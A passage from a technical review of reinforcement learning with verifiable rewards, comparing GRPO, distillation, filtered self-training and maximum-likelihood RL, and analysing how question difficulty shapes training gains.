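Kim and colleagues also suggest why training might hurt performance on hard questions. They grouped each question's 256 answers by final result and measured the entropy of the groups, which is low when a model keeps giving the same result. Entropy fell after training at every level of difficulty, including on questions the base model rarely or never solved. Repeating one result helps when that result is usually right, but on a hard question the model will more often settle on a wrong result and stop producing the occasional correct answer.

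The name "Matthew effect" covers three claims. These data clearly support the first, that easier questions gain most, as long as "easier" means a middling initial success rate rather than a nearly perfect one. The second, that hard questions gain nothing, is nearly true for these two models, although the average success rate on those questions rose slightly. The third, that hard questions get worse, lacks enough support. Kim and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that RLVR improves performance on easier questions "to the detriment of" the most difficult ones, which is hard to reconcile with the small average gains in the two lowest bins of the training set.

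Kim, Shrestha and colleagues have softened other parts of their wording since May 2025. In the latest arXiv version, the abstract presents their explanation of distillation as a conjecture, though the body still states it as a finding. *RLVR vs. Distillation*, the NeurIPS version, limits its title to mathematical reasoning. Its abstract also drops the claim, kept in the longer version, that the trained models wrote good answers absent from the base model's output.

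### Training the base model on its own correct answers

That claim is based on a self-distillation experiment, in which a model learns from answers generated by itself or a closely related model. If RLVR only makes the base model's existing correct answers more frequent, fine-tuning the base model on those answers should help about as much. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on its own correct answers and, separately, on correct answers from its RLVR-trained version. They also fine-tuned the RLVR-trained models on their own correct answers.

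| Model | Source of the answers | 1.5B: training accuracy (%) | 1.5B: test accuracy (%) | 3B: training accuracy (%) | 3B: test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | no fine-tuning | 64.0 | 62.6 | 59.3 | 54.9 |
| Base | base model | 74.7 | 63.4 | 73.6 | 58.7 |
| Base | RLVR model | 80.5 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 64.5 |
| RLVR | no further fine-tuning | 80.9 | 74.8 | 67.9 | 63.6 |
| RLVR | RLVR model | 84.4 | 74.4 | 72.1 | 64.4 |

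On the test questions, the smaller base model gained 0.8 points from its own answers and 11.6 points from the trained model's answers. The larger gain almost closed the gap to RLVR. The 0.8-point gain may not be real, since the paper elsewhere reports a different test accuracy, 60.6%, for the same base model. That discrepancy is far too small to explain the difference of nearly 11 points between the two sources of answers.

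The evidence is clearer for the larger model, which reached 73.6% accuracy on the training questions with either set of answers. On the test questions, the student that learned from the trained model's answers scored 5.8 points higher than the other student. Both students had learned only from correct answers, so something other than correctness made the trained model's answers more useful on new problems.

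Kim and colleagues could not identify what that was from surface features of the text. The trained models' answers were not longer than the base models' and contained fewer phrases such as "wait" or "let's verify", which researchers often take as signs of careful reasoning.

This counts against the simplest version of the view that RLVR only reweights what the base model can already do, in which it selects correct answers and changes nothing else. It doesn't rule out a version in which the reweighting builds up over many updates. Fine-tuning on the base model's correct answers keeps its good and bad methods in roughly their original proportions, including methods that reached the right result by luck. RLVR samples new answers after every update, so over hundreds of updates it can make a rare but reliable method the usual one. The trained model's answers could then differ greatly from typical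 base answers without containing anything the base model never writes. Repeated rounds of self-distillation would have been a closer comparison than a single round.

### Other tests of the reweighting view

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) offers the strongest evidence for reweighting. It introduced power sampling, which draws whole answers from a base model, favouring those to which the model assigns the highest probability. The method uses no checker or further training, and the paper reports accuracy similar to that of reinforcement learning.

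Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, could not reproduce that parity with newer models. On MATH500, power sampling raised the accuracy of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling, but they remained about 8 to 12 points behind their RLVR versions. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling did not consistently raise accuracy, and the answers more often repeated themselves endlessly or ended without a result.

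They then looked for the smallest change to the base model's output that would recover the benefit of training. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote each answer, but wherever its most likely next token differed from that of its GRPO-trained version, they used the trained model's token. This happened at only about 4% of positions, but accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%.

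Using the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, with the same opening word, helped much less, giving an accuracy of 14.7%. Most of the benefit therefore came from tokens that the base model did not rank first, and making it choose its top token more consistently did not supply them. The trained model's answers were also twice as long as the base model's and used "Wait" about six times each, compared with 0.3 times. The plain, direct answers that Kim and colleagues found are evidently not a general result of RLVR.

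A base model may sometimes take a step that is not its most likely choice. Yang tested this on 40 physics problems that the base models solved in one to four of eight attempts and the trained models solved more often. A language model compared a correct answer from the trained model with a wrong one from the base model, without being told which was which, and identified the step that made the difference. On 12 problems, the answers differed only in form or grading. On the other 28, the language model found 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared in other answers from the base model. In 17 cases, the base model had written the step in wrong answers but had not carried it through. Because the base models sometimes solved all of these problems, the result explains gains in reliability but cannot rule out new steps on problems they never solved.

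These findings can be reconciled because a base model can make each choice in a good solution fairly often and still almost never make all of them in one attempt. Each choice would then look unsurprising, which fits the low perplexities that Yue and colleagues measured, but the complete solution would be missing from any realistic sample. Kim and colleagues write that good answers were "absent" from the base model's output, but the experiment supports the weaker claim that they were too rare to appear and too rare to learn from by filtering.

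### Distillation with and without new knowledge

Yue and colleagues attributed the distilled model's wider coverage to reasoning patterns learned from DeepSeek-R1. Kim and colleagues suspected that new mathematical knowledge was the cause instead. DeepSeek had trained the model on about 800,000 answers, which probably also taught it mathematics that was not in its pretraining data.

To separate the two, they compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two distilled versions. One was DeepSeek's public model, trained on the 800,000 answers. They made the other themselves and meant it to learn a style of reasoning but no new mathematics:

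1. The base model answered each of the 7,500 MATH training questions 256 times, and Kim and colleagues discarded every question that it never solved.
2. QwQ-32B, a much stronger reasoning model, wrote eight answers to each remaining question.
3. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on up to four correct answers per question.

The resulting "reasoning-only" model reached 68% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 60% for the base model, but its coverage did not improve. On both MATH500 and AIME 2025, it led with few attempts, but the base model overtook it with many. DeepSeek's distilled model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 70.0%, against 56.7% for the base model, a lead of four questions on a 30-question test. The base model's score was no higher with 512 attempts.

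| Test questions by correct base answers out of 256 | DeepSeek's distilled model | Reasoning-only model |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (18 questions): fell to zero | 2 | 7 |
| 5–16 (34 questions): fell to a lower bin | 0 | 10 |

The reasoning-only model's losses are harder to attribute to chance than those after RLVR. If the base model's counts were spread evenly within each bin, about three questions in each row would move down when the untrained model was run a second time. The reasoning-only model lost seven questions in one row and ten in the other. The paper's clearest evidence that training can damage performance on hard questions therefore comes from ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. This suggests that the damage may come less from the algorithm than from training only on questions the model can already solve.

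Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation increases coverage only when it adds new knowledge, and that a better style of reasoning increases accuracy but not coverage. They call the usual comparison between RLVR and distillation apples to oranges, because RLVR uses only the model's own answers while distillation adds a teacher's.

Their experiment does not isolate knowledge, though. The reasoning-only model was trained on fewer than 30,000 answers, while DeepSeek's was trained on 800,000. The two also had different teachers, and the reasoning-only model was trained on none of the questions the base model could not solve. Any of these differences might explain the gap in coverage. Discarding unsolved questions also does not keep out all new knowledge, because a strong teacher can solve a familiar problem with a theorem the student has never used. A better test would train the student on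 the same number of answers from the same teacher, once for questions it can solve and once for questions it cannot. Another would limit DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions the student can solve.

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), however, in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, attribute distillation's advantage over reinforcement learning on a pretrained model to a more flexible style of reasoning. Kim and colleagues' results do not rule this out, because 30,000 worked answers may be too few to teach a small model to reason flexibly on problems it almost never solves.

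## A vision-language model trained on its own correct answers

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models once on the models' own correct answers, which helped much more on the training questions than on new ones. In October 2025, Guo and colleagues repeated a similar procedure for five rounds with two vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Easy questions supplied most of the correct answers in the training data, and the hardest supplied almost none. The researchers report that this imbalance grew from round to round, and they call that growth the "Matthew effect". The imbalance follows from simple arithmetic and arises without any reinforcement learning algorithm. There is weaker evidence that the imbalance grew and that it stopped the models from improving.

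### The training loop

The two models were Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct and the smaller InternVL2.5-4B. The training set had 7,183 mathematics questions with images, mostly geometry, and the researchers held back another 797 for testing. The questions came with final answers but no worked solutions. Each round had four steps:

1. The current model writes *K* answers to every question, usually 8 or 16.
2. A program checks the final results and discards the wrong answers.
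3. The researchers fine-tune the original base model, not the current one, on the answers that remain.
4. The newly trained model writes the answers for the next round.

Researchers call this method rejection-sampling fine-tuning, self-improvement or, here, filtered self-training. Like RLVR, it relies on an automatic checker, but the model learns nothing from its wrong answers, and every correct answer counts equally.

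### Why easy questions fill the training data

A question with success rate *p* yields *Kp* correct answers on average, so its expected share of the training data is *p* divided by the sum of the success rates of all questions.

| Success rate | Average number of training examples, *K* = 8 | Chance of no example, *K* = 8 | Chance of no example, *K* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.2 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
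| 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.4% | below 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.02 | 0.16 | 85% | 72% |

Drawing more answers per question makes a hard question less likely to be missing altogether, but it doesn't change the expected shares, because doubling *K* doubles the expected number of examples from every question. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a larger *K* helped only at first. After one round, the model trained with 16 answers per question was 3.89 points ahead of the one trained with 4, but after five rounds it was 0.39 points behind.

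The researchers measured the imbalance by sorting the questions into five levels of roughly equal size, according to how well Qwen2-VL did in 64 attempts at each question. The easiest level made up 51.1% of the model's correct answers and, with *K* = 16, the hardest made up 1.5%. This confirms the arithmetic but adds little to it, because the hardest level consists of questions the model rarely solved, which could not have supplied many correct answers.

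### What changed over five rounds

The arithmetic does not imply that the imbalance grows. Suppose one round of training raises the success rate from 0.9 to 0.95 on an easy question and from 0.1 to 0.2 on a hard one. The easy question then supplies 4.75 times as many examples as the hard one, down from nine times.

Guo and colleagues' evidence of growth is an experiment with *K* = 4, in which questions the model answered correctly all four times took up more of the training set each round, while those it answered correctly once took up less. But they grouped questions by the model's current success, not its initial success. When the model goes from one correct answer to four on a question, that question moves from the second group to the first, so the same trend would appear if the model were learning the hard questions.

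Following individual questions avoids this problem. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) did this for text models. In one science test, hard questions entered the training data once or twice in ten rounds, and easy ones 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 72.4% of the questions in the least-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later, and 91.2% of those in the most-trained quarter were still in theirs. The imbalance therefore lasts, although these figures do not show that it grows. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, ordinary filtered self-training substantially improved Qwen2-VL's performance on the hard questions when the model could see the images.

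Answer length changed more clearly. With *K* = 8, answers to the hardest questions became 56.5% shorter over the five rounds, ending at an average of 136 tokens. They were the longest answers in the first round and the shortest in the last, while answers to the easiest questions stayed about the same length. Some answers had fewer than ten tokens and no reasoning.

Lucky guesses may explain this. Some questions were multiple-choice, and eight random guesses at a question with four options produce two correct answers on average. On a hard question, lucky guesses could easily outnumber correct answers reached by reasoning, and training on them would teach the model to skip the reasoning. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. However, in a variant where the model also corrected its own mistakes, removing answers that contained no reasoning raised average accuracy from 42.9%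 to 44.2%.

Repeating the loop did help. InternVL2.5 averaged 49.7% accuracy when trained on eight answers per question from each of five rounds, compared with 48.1% when trained on 40 answers per question drawn at once from the base model. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, found the same with Google's PaLM 2. Its accuracy on MATH reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many answers. These results fit the idea that reweighting builds up when a model samples again after each round of training.

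The gains soon levelled off, however, and with *K* = 16 accuracy eventually fell. Guo and colleagues blame the imbalance, but there are other possible causes. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the training questions rose steadily while the gains on test questions became small or, for programming, reversed. They suspected that the model was overfitting, or adapting too closely to a small set of training questions. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) also reports gains that shrink over successive rounds, and weak or negative results on tasks too easy or too hard for the model.

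### Four ways to rebalance the data

If the imbalance holds a model back, correcting it should help. Guo and colleagues tried four methods:

- Capping keeps at most four correct answers per question, chosen at random.
- Repetition copies correct answers until every question with at least one has *K* examples.
- Weighted resampling gives a question with *k* correct answers another *K* − *k* attempts.
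- Resampling from partial solutions divides a correct answer into steps and has the model continue from different points, for questions with few correct answers.

The table gives average accuracy (%) after the final round on the held-back questions and two other visual mathematics tests.

| Method | Qwen2-VL, *K* = 8 | Qwen2-VL, *K* = 16 | InternVL2.5, *K* = 8 | InternVL2.5, *K* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
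| Base model | 31.2 | 31.2 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
| No rebalancing | 41.0 | 41.4 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| Capping | 41.8 | 42.4 | 49.4 | 47.9 |
| Repetition | 42.8 | 42.3 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| Weighted resampling | 42.5 | 42.0 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Partial solutions | 42.3 | 43.9 | 50.8 | 50.0 |

Repetition and partial solutions improved performance in all four settings, while capping and weighted resampling each lowered it in one. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 3.86 points, which matches the gain of the best method in each setting on the 797 held-back questions alone. Over all three tests, the best method gained 2.3 points on average, and the average across all four methods was about 1.1. These gains are small compared with the 7 to 10 points gained from filtered self-training without rebalancing.

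Making the training set more even did not always lead to higher accuracy. For Qwen2-VL with *K* = 16, repetition cut the easiest level's share of the data from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the hardest level's from 1.5% to 6.6%. Resampling from partial solutions evened out the data less but led to higher accuracy. Removing the questions that the model always solved gave 41.3% accuracy, no better than training on the unchanged data. The gains therefore seem to depend on what the model learns from hard questions as well as on their share of the data.

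Repetition also cannot help with questions that have no correct answer to copy. Since it gives every solved question the same number of examples, the shares of 24.8% and 6.6% imply that the model solved only about a quarter as many of the hardest questions as of the easiest. Giving questions equal weight changes the goal of training. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that when the model generates fresh answers at each update, equal weighting makes training maximise roughly the average logarithm of the success rate. Raising a success rate from 0.01 to 0.02 then counts as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8.

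Higher accuracy did not always come with more careful reasoning. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify Qwen2-VL's wrong answers. It labeled 36 wrong answers as containing no reasoning after ordinary filtered self-training, compared with 182 after capping and 153 after resampling from partial solutions. InternVL2.5 rarely made this kind of error.

### Earlier work on text models

Researchers working on text models had noticed the imbalance years earlier. In 2023, Singh and colleagues kept at most ten correct answers per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. Their largest gains came on questions that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and pass@k rose at every *k* they tested. So filtered self-training does not always reduce coverage, at least with a cap on correct answers per problem.

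Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, examined MetaMathQA, a popular training set of answers written by GPT-3.5. Its creators had sampled the same number of answers for every question and got no correct answer for 51.1% of the hardest MATH questions. (The match with Guo and colleagues' 51.1% is a coincidence.) Tong and colleagues built two alternatives. In one, they aimed for 40 correct answers to every question. In the other, they aimed for more correct answers to harder questions, up to 192 each. Some questions fell short of these targets even after thousands of attempts.

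The second dataset raised average accuracy by 4.5 points over ordinary filtering for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, but by only about one point for two stronger models. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had little left to learn from these questions. They also found that adding a single correct answer for each neglected hard question made little difference on MATH. Their method is distillation rather than self-training, because a separate model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, generated all the answers. Producing two sets of roughly 590,000 examples took about 150 million answers.

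Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) studied repeated rounds of self-training in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*. "Tail narrowing", a term they took from earlier studies, is the gradual loss of rare answers, including those to hard questions. Accuracy stopped rising after about three rounds. When they supplied a reference solution for every question the model had failed, accuracy was higher at every sample count they tried. This suggests that the missing questions matter, but the reference solutions also added knowledge from outside the model.

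They then compared extra attempts with hints. The results for Llama2-7B show that having more solved questions does not guarantee better training.

| Method | Training questions solved (%) | Attempts (millions) | Average test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 attempts per question | 52.6 | 0.24 | 21.5 |
| Up to 128 further attempts on hard questions | 80.7 | 1.67 | 23.8 |
| Final answer as a hint | 99.0 | 0.37 | 23.4 |
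| Partial reference solution as a hint | 82.0 | 0.38 | 25.9 |

When shown the final answer, the model produced a "correct" solution to nearly every question, but these solutions were less useful for training than those it completed from a partial solution. A model that knows the answer can work backwards to it without sound reasoning. Hard questions carry a similar risk even without hints. Koh and colleagues found that favouring hard questions increased the number of correct answers with flawed reasoning by about 9%, as judged by GPT-4o.

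### What carries over to RLVR

The imbalance also occurs in filtered self-training, which computes no advantages and does not penalize wrong answers, so it does not depend on a policy-gradient algorithm such as GRPO. Any method that trains on a model's own correct answers will have fewer of them for hard questions.

A question that the model always solves supplies the most examples in filtered self-training, but it has no influence on a GRPO update because all its rollouts score the same. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) argues that questions of medium difficulty therefore dominate reinforcement learning, in vision-language models too. Questions the model always solves can waste rollouts in GRPO, but they cannot crowd out other questions as they did in Guo and colleagues' training data.

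In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared filtered self-training with GRPO by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 counting puzzles of mixed difficulty. The 34 hard puzzles supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers used for filtered self-training. On 100 hard test puzzles, the base model scored 29.0%. Models scored 23.3% to 29.7% after filtered self-training, depending on the training puzzles, and 40.7% to 58.0% after GRPO. When the training puzzles included hard ones, more than three quarters of GRPO's overall gain came from the hard test puzzles. The answers also became longer, whereas those in Guo and colleagues' experiment became shorter.

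This is the opposite of a Matthew effect, but the set-up favours that result. The base model already solved 92% of the easy puzzles, so it had little room to improve on them. The "hard" puzzles were also not much beyond its ability. Chaudhry sorted puzzles by difficulty using eight randomly sampled answers, but tested the models by always taking the most likely token. That change raised the base model's overall accuracy from 42.5% to 67.3%. Given 64 attempts, the base model solved 98 of the first 100 test puzzles, and GRPO did not improve on that.

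Chaudhry's version of filtered self-training was also a weak one. It put no cap on easy puzzles and drew answers only once, from the base model. Three rounds of sampling closed about 30% of the gap to GRPO on one set of puzzles. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, drew new answers throughout training and came much closer to GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on correct answers alone averaged 56.1% accuracy on three mathematics tests, against 56.3% with GRPO. Training on correct answers alone brought faster improvement than GRPO at first, but the model's entropy also fell quickly. Xiong and colleagues believe this limited its exploration and allowed GRPO to overtake it.

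## How a question's success rate sets its pull on training

In GRPO, a question changes the model only when some of its rollouts are right and others are wrong. Such a mix is common for questions of medium difficulty and rare for hard ones, which largely explains why hard questions improve slowly or not at all. Maximum-likelihood reinforcement learning compensates by giving more weight to rare correct answers, and it has improved coverage in several experiments. But a weak training signal cannot explain why success rates on some hard questions fall.

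### Only mixed groups change the model

Suppose that the model writes *G* rollouts for a question and *k* of them are correct. A correct rollout scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so the mean score is *k*/*G* and the standard deviation is σ = √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. GRPO gives a rollout with score *r* the advantage

*A* = (*r* − *k*/*G*) / σ.

When *k* of a question's *G* rollouts are correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of √((*G* − *k*)/*k*) and each wrong one has −√(*k*/(*G* − *k*)). If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. If four of the eight are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1.

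Subtracting the mean shows whether a rollout did better or worse than expected. Older algorithms such as PPO train a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO's simpler method becomes equivalent to using a perfect critic as data grows.

All *G* rollouts are right with probability *p*^*G* and all are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. Such unanimous groups have no effect on the update, and the probability of a mixed group is

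1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*.

| Success rate (*p*) | Mixed groups, *G* = 8 | Mixed groups, *G* = 16 | Mixed groups, *G* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 0.3 | 94.2% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With eight rollouts, a question with a success rate of 0.3 produces a mixed group about 12 times as often as one with a rate of 0.01. Larger groups help hard questions most, but they don't reduce the average number of rollouts needed for each correct answer. At *p* = 0.001, that average is 1,000 whatever the group size. *CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) estimates that such a question may need 10,000 or more rollouts per update for a stable signal. On average, 10,000 rollouts would contain about ten correct answers.

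Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how often a group of rollouts would give no signal because all were correct or all were wrong. They used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that Llama 3.1 8B had attempted 64 times each. With 8 rollouts per question, this would happen to 44% of groups. The figure falls to 32% with 16 rollouts and 17% with 64. Both easy and hard questions contribute, since Llama solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0% in none.

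### How far a mixed group moves the model

For every rollout, there is a direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that rollout more likely. The GRPO update for a question is the average of these directions, each multiplied by the rollout's advantage. Write *d*₊ for the average direction of the correct rollouts and *d*₋ for that of the wrong ones. The *k* correct rollouts contribute

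*k* × √((*G* − *k*)/*k*) × *d*₊ = √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) × *d*₊,

and the wrong ones contribute the same multiple of *d*₋ with a minus sign. Dividing by *G* gives

update = σ × (*d*₊ − *d*₋).

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The contrast in brackets points from the wrong answers towards the correct ones, and σ scales it. With eight rollouts, σ is 0.33 if one is correct, 0.5 if four are, and 0 if all or none are. The identity holds for any group size and any model, as long as each answer scores 0 or 1. It leaves out the terms that limit how far GRPO can move the model.

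Bay and Yearick describe σ as the size of the learning signal, but the length of the contrast also matters. A single correct rollout contains many accidental choices of wording and method that would largely cancel out in an average over four. *ThinkPrior* (2026) shows that the squared advantages add up to the same total in every mixed group. If the directions of different rollouts were unrelated, all mixed groups would move the model about equally far, but more of the movement would be noise when only one rollout was correct. A hard question produces few mixed groups, and those it does produce are less informative.

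The identity also makes it easy to compare GRPO with two of its variants:

- **Dr. GRPO** subtracts the mean but does not divide by σ. Its update is σ² times the contrast, so it reduces the influence of lopsided groups further. A group with one correct rollout in eight has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group in GRPO, and 44% in Dr. GRPO.
- **DAPO** keeps the division, discards unanimous groups and continues sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones. This avoids wasted updates, but a hard question still enters the batch only when the model happens to solve it.

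Bay and Yearick simulated GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO on 6,000 artificial questions with success rates drawn from Big-Math. Each question had a single parameter of its own, so training on one could not affect another. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the hardest quarter of the questions had an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Part of this difference may come from step size, because σ² is never more than half of σ, which makes Dr. GRPO slower on every question unless its learning rate is higher. DAPO was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many rollouts. The simulation gave it an advantage by resampling the same question until a mixed group appeared, whereas the real algorithm moves on to other questions.

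### What each algorithm maximises

Two papers report opposite patterns in how GRPO weights questions by success rate, and both are correct because they measure different things. *MCPO* (2026) reports a weight that peaks at a success rate of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Bay and Yearick report a weight that is lowest at 0.5 and highest at both ends.

*MCPO* measures the weight on the contrast between correct and wrong answers. For large groups, this weight is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the success rate. Bay and Yearick measure the weight on the gradient of *p*, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. This gradient equals the contrast multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), so the same change in the parameters moves the success rate much less when *p* is near 0 or 1. Dividing √(*p*(1 − *p*)) by *p*(1 − *p*) gives Bay and Yearick's weight, 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is large at both ends.

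| Algorithm (large groups) | Weight on the contrast | Weight on a gain in *p* | Quantity maximised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient, Dr. GRPO | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1 | *p* |
| GRPO | √(*p*(1 − *p*)) | 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) | 2 arcsin √*p* |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 − *p* | 1/*p* | ln *p* |

The last column comes from Davis and Recht, who showed that each algorithm maximises the average of some increasing function of the success rate. The weight on a gain in *p* is the slope of that function. For GRPO, the function is the arcsine of the square root, so raising a success rate from 0.01 to 0.02 counts about four times as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51. Under the logarithm it counts 35 times as much, and under the plain objective the two gains count equally.

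All three functions are highest at *p* = 1, so a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited training would end up solving every solvable question whichever function it maximised. Davis and Recht compare choosing among them to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification. They see no general reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain success rate, and they doubt that the practical effects are easy to predict when a model trains on many questions at once. The choice still matters because it affects which questions the model learns first, and real training runs stop before the model has learned every solvable question.

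GRPO's extra weight on hard questions is also smaller in practice than the formula predicts, because the formula holds only for groups large enough to contain both right and wrong answers. If groups were very large, Big-Math questions with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 would supply 13.9% of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of eight, they supplied 14.3% under Dr. GRPO and 17.0% under GRPO.

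The mix of questions in the training set also matters. In *SoftmaxGRPO*, Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026) measured how much of GRPO's gradient came from questions of different difficulty in training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, questions with success rates of at least 0.9 supplied 36.4% of the gradient, and those below 0.2 supplied 4.7%. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the shares were 9.6% and 12.2%. These measurements are rough. On GSM8K, questions with rates between 0.2 and 0.5 supplied 4.3%, but those between 0.5 and 0.7 supplied 40.1%, a jump that the weights cannot explain.

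### How much longer a hard question takes

A toy model, constructed here for illustration, shows how these weights affect learning speed. Each question has only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and a single parameter θ that determines the probability of the right one:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ).

This is a two-way softmax, the function that language models use to turn internal scores into probabilities. Questions share no parameters. For this function, the slope of *p* with respect to θ is *p*(1 − *p*). If *w*(*p*) is the weight on a gain in *p*, training changes θ at the rate *w*(*p*) × *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying by the slope again gives the speed at which the success rate rises:

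d*p*/d*t* = *w*(*p*) × *p*²(1 − *p*)².

The table compares how long two questions take to reach a success rate of 0.5, one starting at 0.3 and the other at 0.01. The units of time depend on the learning rate, so only the ratios are comparable across rows.

| Objective | d*p*/d*t* | Time from 0.3 | Time from 0.01 | Ratio, very large groups | Ratio, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | *p*²(1 − *p*)² | 3.6 | 108 | 30 | 30 |
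| GRPO | (*p*(1 − *p*))^1.5 | 1.7 | 19.7 | 11 | 23 |
| Maximum likelihood | *p*(1 − *p*)² | 1.4 | 5.6 | 4 | 13 |

Under the plain objective, the hard question takes 30 times as long. When the easier question reaches a success rate of 0.5, the hard one has risen from 0.01 to only 0.0104, compared with 0.012 under GRPO and 0.039 under maximum likelihood. If training stopped then, an experimenter would probably conclude that the hard question had not improved under the plain objective or GRPO, although it was on its way to being solved.

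Small groups remove much of the benefit of extra weight, because an algorithm cannot give weight to a correct answer that isn't in the group. With groups of eight, GRPO's ratio roughly doubles and maximum likelihood's triples. These figures use the average update and ignore noise, which would affect hard questions most.

The size of the ratios depends on the simplifying assumptions. In the equation from Heckel and colleagues, training changes the probabilities of answers directly instead of through a parameter, so d*p*/d*t* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) × *w*(*p*). The three ratios for large groups are then only 5.4, 3.3 and 2.0. The order is the same, but the hard question lags by much less.

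Kim and colleagues' results can be used to roughly test the two versions. Their smaller model was trained with Dr. GRPO, so the plain objective applies. For each version, the table below uses the training time that reproduces the rise from 37.7% to 74.3% in one group of training questions, and shows the resulting predictions for the other two groups. As before, the initial success rates are the midpoints of the groups.

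| Correct base answers out of 256 | Success rate before (%) | Observed after (%) | Predicted by Heckel and colleagues' equation (%) | Predicted by the toy model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65–128 | 37.7 | 74.3 | 74.3 (fitted) | 74.3 (fitted) |
| 17–64 | 15.8 | 40.5 | 47 | 39 |
| 1–4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

The toy model is close for the middle group and predicts almost no improvement on the hardest questions. The equation from Heckel and colleagues predicts too much improvement for both. Two data points cannot settle which model is better, but they show that ordinary training with a weak signal could produce gains as uneven as those Kim and colleagues observed, even if the model could learn to solve the hard questions. The hardest group improved slightly more than the toy model predicts. Training on other questions may have helped, or the base model may have solved a few questions in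 the group more often than the group's midpoint suggests.

### Maximum-likelihood reinforcement learning

Supervised learning usually maximises the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* applies the same objective to answers that a program can only mark right or wrong, with a method called MaxRL. The paper connects the logarithm with pass@k through the series

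ln *p* = −[(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²/2 + (1 − *p*)³/3 + …].

Each power (1 − *p*)^*k* equals 1 minus pass@k. Maximising ln *p* therefore means maximising pass@1, plus half of pass@2, plus a third of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, so it gives no extra weight to rare successes.

MaxRL slightly changes GRPO's advantage by dividing by the group's mean score instead of its standard deviation. If one rollout in eight is correct, it has an advantage of 7 and each wrong one has −1. These advantages are 2.65 and −0.38 in GRPO, and 0.875 and −0.125 in Dr. GRPO. If seven in eight are correct, MaxRL gives each correct rollout only 0.14, compared with 0.38 in GRPO.

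With a finite number of rollouts, MaxRL includes only the first *T* terms of the series, where *T* is one less than the number of rollouts. The weight on a gain in *p* is then

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*)/*p*,

which can never exceed *T*. At *p* = 0.01, full maximum likelihood would give a weight of 100, but MaxRL with 16 rollouts gives about 14. More rollouts therefore bring the objective closer to full maximum likelihood, whereas in the plain algorithm they only reduce noise.

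The researchers tested MaxRL in four settings:

- **Image classification.** They trained a network to name the object in a picture and rewarded it only for the right class. Exact maximum likelihood is possible here, and MaxRL came close to it given enough rollouts. Plain policy gradient made almost no progress from its low starting point, even with 1,024 rollouts per image.
- **Mazes.** A tiny model with three million parameters learned to solve mazes, with a million different ones to train on. MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze did better than plain policy gradient with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.
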